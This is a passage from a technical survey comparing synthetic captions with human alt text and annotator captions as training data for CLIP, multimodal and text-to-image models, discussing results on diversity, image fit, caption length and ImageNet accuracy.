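Words are not independent, but averaging over more of them still reduces the variance a lot in practice. Janga and Zhan (2026) used GPT-2 to score human-written passages from Wikipedia, news and product reviews in *How Short Is Too Short?*, a study of how well detectors of AI-written text work on short passages. The standard deviation of the average score was 1.37 for passages of 10 tokens and 0.42 for passages of 200, so the variance fell by a factor of about 11 as the length grew by a factor of 20. At that rate, quadrupling the length would cut the variance to a third.

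The results for individual models fit this only partly. Llama has the longest captions and, as expected, the lowest variance. But InternVL3's captions are about a third as long as Qwen's, and their variances are nearly equal. Something besides length must affect the variance, perhaps Qwen's unusual word choices. Scoring only the first ten words of every caption would be a simple way to check.

Noise from short captions can't explain the reversal, because it would also raise the annotators' variance under GPT-2. If anything, correcting for it would widen the models' lead. But uneven length might contribute. Verma, Tomlin and Klein (2023) found in *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* that surprisal in news articles drops sharply over the first words under GPT-2, as the context builds up, but tends to rise under a trigram model. A 16-word caption should therefore have a higher average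 surprisal under GPT-2 than a 77-word caption in the same style. Annotator captions are nearly all about ten words long, whereas the models' captions vary widely in length. Llama's greedy captions have a mean of 77 words and a standard deviation of 108, with a limit of 300 tokens, so a good number of them presumably reached the limit. Greedy decoding often reaches the limit by repeating itself, and repeated text is very predictable to GPT-2.

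Ilinykh and Dobnik suggest instead that annotator captions, being short and formulaic, are closer than model captions to the general English that GPT-2 learned. It's not clear that this explanation works. Closeness to GPT-2's training text would give annotator captions a low average surprisal, but it wouldn't obviously make their surprisals so similar to each other. And in Janga and Zhan's data, the human passages were less predictable to GPT-2 than passages written by two language models, although none of the passages were captions.

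### Five models and one prompt

Using five different models is a reasonable way to mirror five annotators, but people who build training sets often run one captioner over all their images, so the comparison favors synthetic text. On open-ended written questions, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between repeated answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models. If the same holds for captions, five samples from GPT-4o would be more similar to each other than the captions Ilinykh and Dobnik collected from five models.

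Switching between models also adds a peculiar kind of variety, because each model has a fixed style. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, trained a classifier to tell which of four models had written a caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With three of the models, its accuracy stayed above 90% after another language model had paraphrased the captions, so the styles involve more than favourite phrases. For example, Claude tends to mention the lighting, and Gemini the camera angle.

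The bigram scorer was trained on 4,999 other captions from each of the five models, so it can predict their usual phrasing well. COCO's human captions were written by a crowd of online workers and make up a minority of the scorer's training text. They may be harder to predict partly for that reason, which would widen the gap between human and model captions under the bigram scorer. GPT-2 was not trained on the five models' captions.

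Another difficulty is that Ilinykh and Dobnik prompted the models with COCO's rules for annotators, which ask for "all the important parts of the scene" and set no maximum length. For a photograph of a cluttered desk, one annotator wrote "The two monitors are sitting among the laptops." GPT-4o listed the keyboards, the headphones, the smartphone and what was on the screens, then guessed what kind of work the desk was for.

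Identical instructions therefore didn't produce the same task. An online worker has good reason to stop after one sentence and must choose what to put in it, and different workers can choose differently. Models that describe as much as possible leave less out, so their captions will tend to cover the same objects. Surprisal variance would mostly fail to capture this difference. Limiting caption length would at least make the two tasks more similar. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), which also compares COCO captions with those of five models, asked the models for at most two sentences to avoid irrelevant detail.

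Human texts can vary much more in meaning than model texts when the human writers are not annotators. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models describe 1,000 images from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a crowdsourced archive of photographs of places. The mean distance between a text's embedding and the average for its group was 0.73 for the contributors' texts and between 0.39 and 0.42 for the models'. Distinct-2 was also higher for the contributors, at 0.69 against 0.34 to 0.39, though differences in length could account for some of that. Contributors presumably wrote about whatever they knew of a place, including its name and history, so their texts are closer to alt text than to COCO captions. These figures measure diversity across the corpus, so they aren't directly comparable with Ilinykh and Dobnik's within-item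 result.

### How models outscore people

Annotators' captions are an odd standard of variety because they are repetitive themselves. *What's in a Caption?* (Chan, Myers and colleagues, 2022) studied the captions in COCO and in three datasets of short videos (MSVD, MSR-VTT and VATEX). COCO's captions contain 35,341 different words, but 824 of them make up 90% of the text. If one could always pick the most suitable caption for each video, 43 captions from the training set would be enough to match the best captioning model's BLEU score on MSVD, and 156 would be enough on MSR-VTT.

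Chan and colleagues also estimate that a ten-word COCO caption involves only about 3.5 real choices, because the preceding words determine the rest. This is weaker evidence that captions are formulaic than it seems, since Wikipedia text scores 3.7 on the same measure. The measure also treats a word as determined whenever the dataset contains only one continuation of a phrase, even if that phrase occurs just once.

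Human captions usually score lower than model captions when graded the standard way, by counting the phrases that a caption shares with annotator captions of the same picture. Chan and colleagues removed one annotator caption from each picture and graded it against the rest as if a model had written it, repeating this 750 times with random choices. In the COCO results, reported in the supplement to *What's in a Caption?*, the held-out human captions scored 0.152 on BLEU-4 (sequences of up to four words), while the best captioner of the time scored 0.410. On CIDEr, which gives more weight to phrases that are rare in the dataset, the human captions scored 0.788 and the captioner 1.409. Human captions scored higher only on VATEX, and not on every measure.

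Part of the explanation is repetition across the dataset, which gives a captioning model a stock of safe phrases that are likely to match something. Chan and colleagues put more stress on the other part, which is that annotators describe the same picture differently. When an annotator mentions something unusual, the caption shares few phrases with the others and gets a low score. Some captions of one MSR-VTT video about a noodle dish mention decorated chopsticks and a prawn broth, but the more generic "a woman describing a noodle dish in a white bowl" scores 0.978. The average human caption of that video scores 0.403. A captioning model's "there is a man is talking about a dish" beats that average with 0.467, even though it is ungrammatical and the annotators who mention a speaker describe a woman.

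An older result supports this reading. Chen and colleagues collected one extra caption for each COCO test photograph, and these captions scored 0.217 on BLEU-4 against five others. On the 5,000 photographs for which they had 40 captions, the score was 0.471. Having more captions to match against would raise anyone's score, but the increase also means that much of what one annotator writes turns up again if enough other people are asked.

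This kind of grading penalises variety. Chan and colleagues point to two teams that improved their captioners' scores by training on fewer captions per picture, which reduced the disagreement among the captions the models learned from. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 70 ways of grading captions and found that the vast majority of studies still rely on the same five, which agree only weakly with human judgement. Anyone who picks a captioner by its score on such a benchmark and then uses it to write training data may be selecting for bland captions.

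## Replacing web text with synthetic captions in DataComp

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether synthetic captions could replace alt text in CLIP training. They used DataComp, a benchmark for comparing training sets. At each scale, participants start from the same pool of web images with alt text and train the same model in the same way, so only the choice of images and texts differs. The pools hold 12.8 million, 128 million or 1.28 billion pairs, and little was filtered out besides explicit images and copies of test images.

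Training on a pool of *N* pairs always runs for *N* examples, even if the researcher removes some pairs. If 30% of the pairs remain, the model trains on each about 3.3 times. The network and its settings are fixed for each pool size, but the largest pool uses an image encoder with smaller image patches.

Most of the synthetic captions came from BLIP-2, a captioner trained on 129 million web images, including COCO. It wrote one caption per image without seeing the alt text. For a picture of a watch with the alt text "Nautica NAPTYR005", it wrote "nautica men's chronograph watch", which identifies the object but omits the model number.

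### Filtering alt text and replacing the rest

The most successful recipe on the 128-million pool keeps alt text where it fits the image and replaces it elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues use OpenAI's CLIP model to score the similarity between each image and its alt text, and keep the top 30%, or 38.4 million pairs, which sets the cut-off at 0.243. BLIP-2 then captions the other 89.6 million images, and the same CLIP model scores the new captions. The researchers add the pairs that reach 0.243, about 45 million, to the training set and discard the remaining 44 million images because neither text fits well enough. The final set has 83.6 million pairs, slightly more than half of them synthetic.

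These are the results for the 128-million pool, in percent. ImageNet is a zero-shot classification test with 1,000 classes, and the retrieval score is the average Recall@1 on COCO and Flickr30k.

| Training set | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alt text | 128 | 17.6 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| All BLIP-2 captions | 128 | 28.1 | 35.7 | 41.7 |
| Best-fitting 30% of alt text | 38 | 27.3 | 32.8 | 19.7 |
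| Best-fitting 50% of BLIP-2 captions | 64 | 30.2 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| 30% alt text, BLIP-2 for all other images | 128 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| 30% alt text, BLIP-2 for others if it fits | 84 | 31.7 | 36.8 | 38.0 |

Synthetic captions tripled the retrieval score even without filtering. Some of that gain may come from a similarity in style, since the test queries are captions written by annotators and BLIP-2 had been trained on COCO's. On ImageNet, the mixture of web text and synthetic captions was best, but only 1.5 points ahead of filtered BLIP-2 captions alone.

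Most rows of the table differ in both images and text, but Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on identical images with only the text swapped. On the 30% of images with the best-fitting alt text, models trained on alt text reached 27.3% accuracy on ImageNet and those trained on BLIP-2 captions reached 26.1%, although the captions still improved retrieval by more than half. When 90% of the images were kept, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 18.8% with alt text but rose to 27.6% with BLIP-2 captions. The synthetic captions therefore helped mainly by making badly labelled images usable.

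### Better fit, fewer phrases

The BLIP-2 captions fit their images better than the alt text did, with a mean similarity of 0.251 against 0.208. They also tended to be longer, and more of their words named visible things. But as a set they contained fewer unique trigrams than the alt text, even though longer captions should have produced more. Some of the variety in alt text, however, such as "10840 SW 126th St photo067", is of doubtful use for training.

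Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between noise and diversity. Filtering alt text removes text that doesn't match its image, but also much of the diversity. Adding synthetic captions for the discarded images restores diversity, and the similarity threshold keeps noise low.

This account is plausible, but their measurements don't establish it. They counted trigrams in random samples whose size grew with the size of the training set. The mixture has more than twice as many pairs as the filtered alt text, so it would have scored higher on diversity even if the added captions were no more varied than the rest. It also has more images, and the model sees each one fewer times. Any of these differences could have raised the accuracy.

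Another of their experiments comes closer to holding the fit constant. It uses 100 million images from LAION-COCO, a collection whose alt text had already passed a similarity threshold of 0.28. Nguyen and colleagues applied the same threshold to BLIP-2 captions of these images, which left 41 million, and trained one model on each kind of text. The model trained on BLIP-2 captions scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet and 0.2 points higher on the average of all tasks. If the alt text was more varied here too, its extra variety was worth very little at this size. (The two sets could still differ in average fit above the threshold.)

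### Captioners tuned on COCO

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether captioners with high benchmark scores produce good training data. They used BLIP-2, its predecessor BLIP, and CoCa, which was trained on about two billion image-text pairs from the web. They compared captioners before and after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on COCO's annotator-written captions. Fine-tuning raised BLIP-2's CIDEr score on the NoCaps benchmark from 80.6 to 119.7. The researchers trained CLIP on each captioner's output for the whole pool of 128 million image-text pairs.

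| Captioner | Unique trigrams in a million captions | Mean similarity to image | ImageNet | Flickr30k retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCa | 4.45 million | 0.260 | 32.1% | 39.5% |
| CoCa, fine-tuned | 1.81 million | 0.232 | 25.2% | 54.2% |
| BLIP-2 | 2.72 million | 0.251 | 28.1% | 50.7% |
| BLIP-2, fine-tuned | 1.97 million | 0.235 | 22.7% | 54.9% |
| BLIP, fine-tuned | 2.82 million | 0.231 | 20.7% | 49.8% |

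Fine-tuning CoCa cut the number of unique trigrams in its captions by more than half. CLIP models trained on the fine-tuned model's captions scored 6.9 points lower on ImageNet but 14.7 points higher on retrieval. Fine-tuning BLIP-2 changed all three measures in the same directions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the loss of diversity may explain the fall in ImageNet accuracy.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, though, because fine-tuning also lowered the similarity between captions and images. Fine-tuned BLIP fits the diversity explanation poorly, since it has the second-highest number of trigrams but the lowest ImageNet accuracy. Across the five captioners, the rank correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.9 for similarity and 0.3 for trigrams. Five captioners are far too few to settle the matter, but these results favour similarity over diversity as the explanation.

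The similarity score may reward resemblance to web text as well as fit to the image, because the CLIP model that computes it was trained on web text. CoCa's captions often resemble web text. Before fine-tuning, it captioned a used car with an advertisement that begins "find used 2 0 0 1 mercedes benz c 2 4 0 base sedan", and after fine-tuning it wrote "a blue mercedes parked on the side of a road". The second caption is better English but lacks the model name. Classification depends on names for kinds of things, so losing names could hurt ImageNet accuracy regardless of how varied the rest of the wording is. The spaces CoCa puts between digits may also have inflated its trigram count.

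Training only on unfiltered captions from the untuned CoCa model gave slightly higher ImageNet accuracy than the best mixture with BLIP-2 captions (32.1% against 31.7%). Nguyen and colleagues still used BLIP-2 for their other experiments because it did well on both ImageNet and retrieval.

Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of sampling temperatures is perhaps better evidence that diversity helps. A higher temperature makes a captioner choose less probable words more often, while the captioner and the images stay the same. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the ImageNet accuracy of models trained on BLIP-2 captions from 21.2% to 28.1%. Accuracy was 28.0% at a temperature of 1.0 and fell to 25.1% at 1.5. Less probable words presumably make captions more varied but also more often wrong, which would explain why accuracy rose and then fell. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't report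 trigrams or similarity for each temperature.

### Larger pools

The advantage of synthetic captions on ImageNet depends heavily on the size of the pool:

| Training set | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alt text | 2.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% |
| All BLIP-2 captions | 7.6% | 28.1% | 48.7% |
| Best-fitting 30% of alt text | 5.1% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| Best-fitting 50% of BLIP-2 captions | 8.0% | 30.2% | 52.6% |
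| Filter and replace | 7.6% | 31.7% | 59.8% |
| Best-fitting alt text, ImageNet-like images only | 3.9% | 29.7% | 63.1% |
| Filter and replace, ImageNet-like images only | 4.5% | 28.1% | 64.3% |

The last two rows keep only images that resemble ImageNet's training images. Nguyen and colleagues compare these two sets to show diminishing returns from adding BLIP-2 captions, which gained 2.5 points on 400 million pairs and 1.2 points on 1.28 billion. The gain doesn't shrink steadily across all sizes, since adding the captions lost 1.6 points on 128 million pairs. The gap between filtered BLIP-2 captions and filtered alt text changed more, with BLIP-2 captions 2.9 points ahead in both smaller pools and 5.2 points behind in the largest. In retrieval, synthetic captions were well ahead at every size.

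One of Nguyen and colleagues' two hypotheses is that the diversity gap grows with the amount of text. They counted unique nouns and trigrams in samples of increasing size, and both counts rose more slowly for BLIP-2 captions than for alt text. In terms of Heaps' law, the captioner's vocabulary would have a lower exponent *b*.

The other hypothesis is that image quality matters more in large pools. Captioning every image beats keeping the best 30% of alt text at 128 million pairs, but does 9.1 points worse at 1.28 billion. At that size, there are enough well-labelled images to fill the training budget, so there is less to gain from recaptioning the others.

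Image quality can't be the whole explanation, because alt text still does better when both training sets contain only ImageNet-like images. In the largest pool, it reaches 63.1%, compared with 53.3% for BLIP-2 captions alone. The images are not identical, but both sets passed the same kind of image selection, so much of that gap probably comes from the text. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned the filtering thresholds on the 128-million pool and reused them elsewhere, so a different threshold might have suited the BLIP-2 captions better in the largest pool.

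### Mixtures for three kinds of model

Lai and colleagues made a similar comparison using three types of model. Their captioner, tuned on annotator captions, wrote short and descriptive captions for 300 million web images. They trained CLIP, the 1.2-billion-parameter version of a multimodal language model called MM1, and a text-to-image model on different combinations of captions. The table gives MM1's score on tasks with eight worked examples in the prompt. GenEval checks whether generated images show the requested objects with the right number, colour and position.

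| Training text | CLIP, ImageNet | CLIP, COCO text-to-image Recall@1 | MM1, eight examples | Text-to-image, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | 65.7 | 37.0 | 59.7 | 62.3 |
| Short synthetic | 49.1 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 66.1 |
| Descriptive synthetic | 27.3 | 29.0 | 63.7 | 59.1 |
| Alt text and short synthetic | 66.6 | 48.1 | 62.2 | 65.5 |
| Alt text and descriptive synthetic | 66.2 | 46.1 | 64.0 | 67.4 |

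For CLIP, alt text and synthetic captions complement each other. Neither reaches 40% on COCO retrieval by itself, but a mixture of alt text and short captions reaches 48%. The mixture is also slightly better than alt text alone on ImageNet. It worked best with about 40 to 50% alt text. Part of the gain may come simply from having a second text for every image.

Lai and colleagues attribute the benefit of alt text to its variety. In captions of 17,500 images, they counted more unique entities in alt text than in any kind of synthetic caption. But descriptive captions contained more entities than short ones, and models trained on them scored 22 points lower on ImageNet, so the number of entities doesn't predict accuracy among the synthetic captions. Lai and colleagues suggest that these models may do worse because the test uses very short texts such as "a photo of a dog".

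They also used a linear probe to measure what CLIP's image encoder had learned. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the encoder's output with labelled ImageNet images, and it doesn't use the text encoder. It reached 75.7% accuracy when CLIP had been trained on descriptive captions and 78.3% when CLIP had been trained on alt text. That gap is less than three points, compared with 38 points in the zero-shot test. Descriptive captions therefore mostly damaged the connection between images and class names, and did relatively little damage to the visual representation. A user who wants only the image encoder has much less reason to worry about synthetic captions.

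MM1 gained from synthetic captions of either length and depended less on alt text. After instruction tuning, its best average, 58.7, came from dense captions alone, compared with 57.6 for alt text. Mixing short, descriptive and dense captions gave 57.5, and adding captions that incorporated the alt text lowered the average to 55.9. More variety in format didn't help here, although differences of a point or two between single training runs may be chance. In a separate test of mixing ratios, a model trained only on synthetic captions scored 15.5 on zero-shot tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 37.1 reported in the main experiment for descriptive captions alone.

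Descriptive captions gave the text-to-image model its worst results when used alone and its best when mixed with alt text. The mixture may have prepared the model for more prompts, which vary in length and style. Short captions without alt text did nearly as well as the mixture.

### Results with newer captioners

Synthetic captions did worse than alt text on ImageNet even with a stronger captioner than BLIP-2, which suggests that BLIP-2's weakness was not the only cause. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) captioned the roughly 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B, an already filtered collection. Their captioner used LLaMA-3, a much stronger language model than BLIP-2's, and GPT-4V rated its captions 4.14 out of 5 on average, against 3.71 for the alt text. A CLIP model trained only on these captions scored 36.0% on ImageNet, while one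 trained on alt text scored 69.7%.

In this experiment, each image appeared with either its alt text or its synthetic caption, chosen at random in a set proportion. With only 10% alt text, ImageNet accuracy rose to 58.4%, closing two thirds of the gap. Ten percent is about 270 million training examples, enough to include many names. With 50% alt text, accuracy was 67.2%, and no mixture beat alt text alone on ImageNet. Text-to-image retrieval on COCO was best at 50%, with a Recall@1 of 42.7%, compared with 34.1% for synthetic captions alone and 37.7% for alt text alone. Joining the two texts into one caption gave only 43.3% on ImageNet.

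Li and colleagues also found a richer vocabulary in their captions than in the alt text, the opposite of what one would expect from the trigram counts for BLIP-2. They attribute the difference to length, since the synthetic captions average 49 tokens and the alt text averages 10. The model lost 34 points despite the larger total vocabulary.

In August 2026, Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, reported a similar comparison with another captioner, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. They trained CLIP on subsets of DataComp-1B with either the original alt text or new captions:

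| Training examples | ImageNet, alt text | ImageNet, synthetic | COCO image Recall@5, alt text | COCO image Recall@5, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 10% | 9% | 10% | 21% |
| 30.7 million | 20% | 15% | 18% | 31% |
| 128 million | 40% | 23% | 33% | 42% |

The pattern from 2023 holds, and the gap on ImageNet grows from 1 point to 17. Alt text has an advantage here because DataComp-1B contains only images whose alt text passed a filter. The captioner was also small and was prompted to write a "very coarse brief single line". With those instructions, it would probably write "dog" more often than the name of a breed, so this is a poor test of what the strongest captioners of 2026 could do.

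Hochlehnert and colleagues then counted mentions of ImageNet's class names. They found 141 million in 300 million alt texts from DataComp, and 21 million in 300 million synthetic captions of video frames. Some of this gap must come from differences in what the images show. But when the same captioner described both sets of images, CLIP reached 23% on ImageNet with DataComp images and 19% with video frames. Replacing alt texts with synthetic captions lowered accuracy by 17 points, and replacing the images lowered it by another four, which again suggests that the text was the larger problem.

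Missing class names are a more specific explanation than low diversity. Captions could vary widely in their adjectives and sentence patterns and still describe every bird as "a small bird". Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest adding more class names or similar vocabulary to synthetic captions, but don't test this.

CLIP's text encoder may make the problem worse, since it learns language only from the captions. *Language-Image Alignment with Fixed Text Encoders* (2025) replaces it with a pretrained language model that stays fixed. When trained on alt text, the resulting model scores 58.3% on ImageNet, compared with 58.4% for CLIP. When trained on long synthetic captions, it beats CLIP's accuracy by an average of 11.0% across classification and retrieval. This may be partly because the language model's earlier training covered many words that the captions leave out.

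Synthetic captions do better with smaller image sets when alt text is kept in the mixture. In *MobileCLIP2*, Faghri, Vasu and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on 12.8 million filtered images for about 20 passes. Adding synthetic captions to DataComp alt text raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.6% to 51.9% and Flickr30k retrieval from 42.4% to 71.8%. With a better-filtered image collection, the ImageNet gain was smaller, from 49.9% to 54.9%.

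Faghri and colleagues' results also qualify the earlier finding about captioners tuned on COCO. When they fine-tuned a CoCa captioner on COCO, retrieval rose from 68.7% to 76.0% while ImageNet accuracy stayed at 65.9%. Using ten captioners, each tuned on different data to increase diversity, gave no further measurable gain. But the small models trained on the captions learned through distillation, reproducing the similarities that two larger CLIP models assigned to the images and texts, rather than through the usual contrastive loss. The larger models had trained on filtered alt text, so knowledge of names could reach a small model through them even when its own synthetic captions were bland.

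## Several captions per image from different prompts and captioners

The DataComp experiments mostly changed which text went with an image. Another approach is to collect several texts for each image and train on all of them, so that the text varies even for a single image.

### Rewording without the image

Fan and colleagues had a simple reason for rewording captions. CLIP training crops each image differently on every pass but repeats its text word for word, so the text encoder may memorise the wording. Drawing at random from the original text and its four LLaMA rewrites raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for all four training sets, with the same size of image encoder throughout:

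| Training set | Images | Original text | With rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 3 million | 15.8% | 21.5% |
| CC12M | 12 million | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| LAION-400M | about 340 million | 67.0% | 69.3% |

The largest set gained the least, as expected if the problem is memorisation. Size can't be the only factor, though, because RedCaps is as large as CC12M and gained less than half as much. RedCaps comes from Reddit, and with the rewrites, the model trained on it got worse at recognising pet breeds (78.2%, down from 82.7%). Perhaps LLaMA dropped some of the breed names that Reddit users had supplied.

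Simpler rewording improved accuracy much less than rewriting with LLaMA. On CC12M, word-level edits such as replacing words with synonyms brought accuracy to 41.2%, and translating captions into another language and back brought it to 41.6%. A single LLaMA rewrite per caption gave about 45%, whichever examples were in the prompt, and using all four rewrites together gave 48.4%.

LLaMA never saw the images, so its rewrites can't be more accurate than the original captions except by luck. This makes the comparison a better test of variety than most. But going from one rewrite to four also cuts the share of original text from a half to a fifth, which could help by itself if LLaMA's sentences are cleaner than web text. Testing this would require training on a single rewrite without the original. Fan and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the model merely needed better knowledge of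 language, by starting from BERT, a text encoder pretrained on ordinary text, which gave only 42.9%.

Most of the gain is in matching images to text. On CC12M, zero-shot results improved by 8.2 points, while linear-probe results, which depend only on the image encoder, improved by 2.0 points.

### Five roles for one captioner

Huangfu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Role-SynthCLIP*, tried to vary the content of captions as well as their wording by giving a captioner different roles. GPT-5 proposed five: an observer of details, an interpreter of context, a compositional analyst, a narrative setter and an emotional responder. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then wrote a short caption (18 words on average) and a long one (92 words) for each image in each role. It almost always chose the most probable next word, so the differences between captions of one image come from the prompts, not chance.

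A smaller model, trained to imitate GPT-5's judgements, scored each caption for its fit to the image and to the role. Huangfu and colleagues kept the higher-scoring half of the captions for each role and then selected further from those. The resulting dataset has 879,406 images with an average of 3.81 captions each, or about 3.35 million pairs, although they describe it as a million pairs. Their CLIP model must have started from OpenAI's pretrained model, because training from scratch on a million images would not reach its 64.8% on ImageNet.

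These are the Recall@1 scores for the smaller of their two model sizes. Urban-1k is a retrieval test with long captions.

| Model | Images or pairs | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image | Flickr30k, image to text | Flickr30k, text to image | Urban-1k, image to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP | 1 million | 56.6 | 37.3 | 84.4 | 66.8 | 91.7 |
| FIX-CLIP | 1 million | 60.9 | 44.8 | 88.4 | 77.4 | 80.9 |
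| FIX-CLIP | 5 million | 61.3 | 47.0 | 89.1 | 79.5 | 88.0 |
| Role-SynthCLIP | 1 million | 64.1 | 43.2 | 89.3 | 73.3 | 96.3 |

Role-SynthCLIP's headline result is 64.1% in image-to-text search on COCO, 2.8 points above FIX-CLIP trained on five million pairs. FIX-CLIP is an earlier method that uses about 20 generic prompts. In text-to-image search, Role-SynthCLIP is 3.8 points behind it. Averaged over both directions on COCO and Flickr30k, Role-SynthCLIP is also slightly behind FIX-CLIP trained on only one million pairs (67.5 against 67.9). Its lead in the overall average comes from Urban-1k, where ordinary fine-tuning also beats FIX-CLIP. Huangfu and colleagues suspect that the text encoder can't compress such dense captions into one vector well enough for text-to-image search.

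It's hard to attribute the gain to the roles, because Huangfu and colleagues don't show that FIX-CLIP used the same captioner, and they also changed the training loss so that all captions of an image count as correct. They report no numerical measure of diversity. To show that roles change the captioner's behaviour, they give only maps of where it attends in the image, for instance when it writes "buildings" in three of the roles.

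Their closest control replaces the roles with several generic prompts. With the larger CLIP model, it scored 64.3% on COCO image-to-text retrieval, compared with 68.6% for the roles. But they don't name the captioner for this control either, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning (66.3%), so it may have been a weak baseline. Removing any one role lowered the score by 0.9 to 1.9 points, with the observer of details mattering most and the emotional responder least. Replacing the filter with random selection lowered it by 1.6 points, about as much as removing a role, so caption accuracy probably explains part of the gain. They don't report a run with the same number of captions per image, all written in one role and filtered in the same way.

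### Captions that make matching too easy

Detailed captions can also hurt contrastive training by making images too easy to tell apart. *TIPSv2* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained an image-text model on 116 million web images with two kinds of synthetic caption. PaliGemma's were short, such as "A panda bear laying on a branch in a tree." Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote more detailed ones from the image, the alt text and PaliGemma's caption. For the same picture, its caption added that the panda was napping, with its legs dangling and its head on the branch.

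In preliminary experiments, for which Cao and colleagues give no figures, the detailed captions did worse than expected when used alone. Their explanation is that so much detail makes the contrastive task trivial. The formula for the loss shows how this could happen. If the model gives the right text a probability of *p*, the loss for that image is −log *p*, and its slope with respect to the scaled similarity *s* of the right pair is

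$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial s}=p-1$$

In the invented batch of three pairs from earlier, the sea painting scored 3 with its own text and 0 with the other two, so *p* was 0.91 and the slope was −0.09. If a more detailed text raises the 3 to a 6, *p* becomes 0.995 and the slope only −0.005, so training on the pair barely changes the model. If a model can recognise the panda picture by its greenery or its branch, training does little to make it learn what dangling legs look like.

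The remedy was to switch randomly between detailed and short captions. Cao and colleagues tested this in models with one or two summary vectors per image. In the two-vector models, one vector is trained on alt text and the other on synthetic captions.

| Texts used in training | COCO, image-to-text Recall@1 | ImageNet, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| One vector: alt text, short | 72.3 | 80.4 |
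| One vector: alt text, short, detailed | 74.4 | 81.2 |
| Two vectors: alt text; short | 70.0 | 84.3 |
| Two vectors: alt text; short and detailed | 76.2 | 84.3 |

Adding detailed captions clearly helped retrieval. On Flickr30k, it also raised text-to-image Recall@1 from 81.7% to 85.4%. But Gemini is a different captioner from PaliGemma and had more information, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from mixed lengths and how much from better captions. It also has no row for detailed captions alone, which would be needed to test the explanation.

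Lai and colleagues instead attributed the poor results of descriptive captions to the very short test sentences, and their linear probe supports this explanation. If the training task had been too easy to teach the model much, the image encoder should also have become much worse, but it became only slightly worse. The short test sentences and an overly easy task could both have contributed. Comparing the training loss on short and detailed captions would be an easy way to check whether detailed captions make the task trivial.

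### Caption length and generated images

Text-to-image models allow a cleaner test of caption length. In *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) continued training an early version of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on a million images. Every run used the same images in the same order, and only the captions changed. They then generated ten images for each of more than 4,000 prompts, which were about 1,000 short prompts, each in four versions of increasing detail.

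Models trained on captions from stronger captioners followed prompts better. Captions of up to 60 words from InternVL2-76B, the strongest of the three captioners, gave the best results, but InternVL2-76B also kept to the requested length more reliably than the others, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of captioner strength and caption length. But given a prompt of a few words, the model trained on these dense captions often produced bland images with grey backgrounds, and its ten images for one prompt looked more alike than those from the model trained on alt text. Brack and colleagues think that a model trained on captions that describe everything makes the most generic choice when a prompt leaves something out.

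They next kept InternVL2 as the captioner and varied only the caption length, with limits of 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, or a random length for each image. Random lengths gave the best prompt following on their own prompts, recovered much of the lost visual appeal and made images generated from the same prompt more varied again. Some of these gains may come from including short captions, since 5-word captions alone gave images about as attractive as alt text did. But that can't explain why prompt following was best with random lengths.

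A second set of prompts, GenAI-Bench, supports most of these results. The score estimates how well an image shows what the prompt asks for:

| Training captions | Score |
|---|---|
| Alt text | 0.602 |
| Up to 60 words | 0.658 |
| Random length | 0.650 |
| Random length, new caption on each pass | 0.655 |
| Random length, written by personas | 0.631 |

Captions of random length do slightly worse than long captions here, so it is safer to conclude that they improve the look and variety of the images with little or no loss in prompt following.

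Brack and colleagues also raised InternVL2's sampling temperature to 1.5, which varies the wording without changing the captioner or the requested length. The image model then produced slightly more attractive and more varied images, and followed prompts as well as before. This is probably the study's most direct evidence that varied wording helps. A manual check of some captions found no wrong descriptions at that temperature, so the change apparently didn't reduce accuracy much.

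Showing a new caption of each image on every pass had no clear benefit, although Fan and colleagues did something similar for CLIP. This may be because the generator wasn't memorising its captions. It did about as well with 66,000 images shown 15 times as with a million shown once. Fan and colleagues trained a CLIP model on LAION-400M for 32 full passes.

### Why personas helped one model and hurt another

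The personas contrast most sharply with Role-SynthCLIP. Brack and colleagues wrote 20 of them, including a photographer, a biologist, a chef, a poet and a child. For each image, InternVL2 chose suitable personas and wrote captions in their voices. The captions varied widely in style, but the model trained on them was much worse at following prompts.

The captions suggest why. For a picture of two smoothie bowls, the student lists strawberries, kiwi, pomegranate seeds and edible flowers. The poet calls it "a symphony of colors and flavors" and mentions petals and "juicy gems". A contrastive model might still match the poet's caption to the right picture, because few other images in the batch would fit it. But a generator has to learn what to draw from that caption, so it could easily learn that "gems" are pieces of fruit.

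The two experiments differ in other ways too. Huangfu and colleagues filtered their captions for accuracy, and four of their five roles describe fairly concrete things. They also trained on nearly four captions per image. The persona run used one per image, so the personas made the dataset more varied as a whole but did not vary the descriptions of any single image.

### A mixture of four captioners

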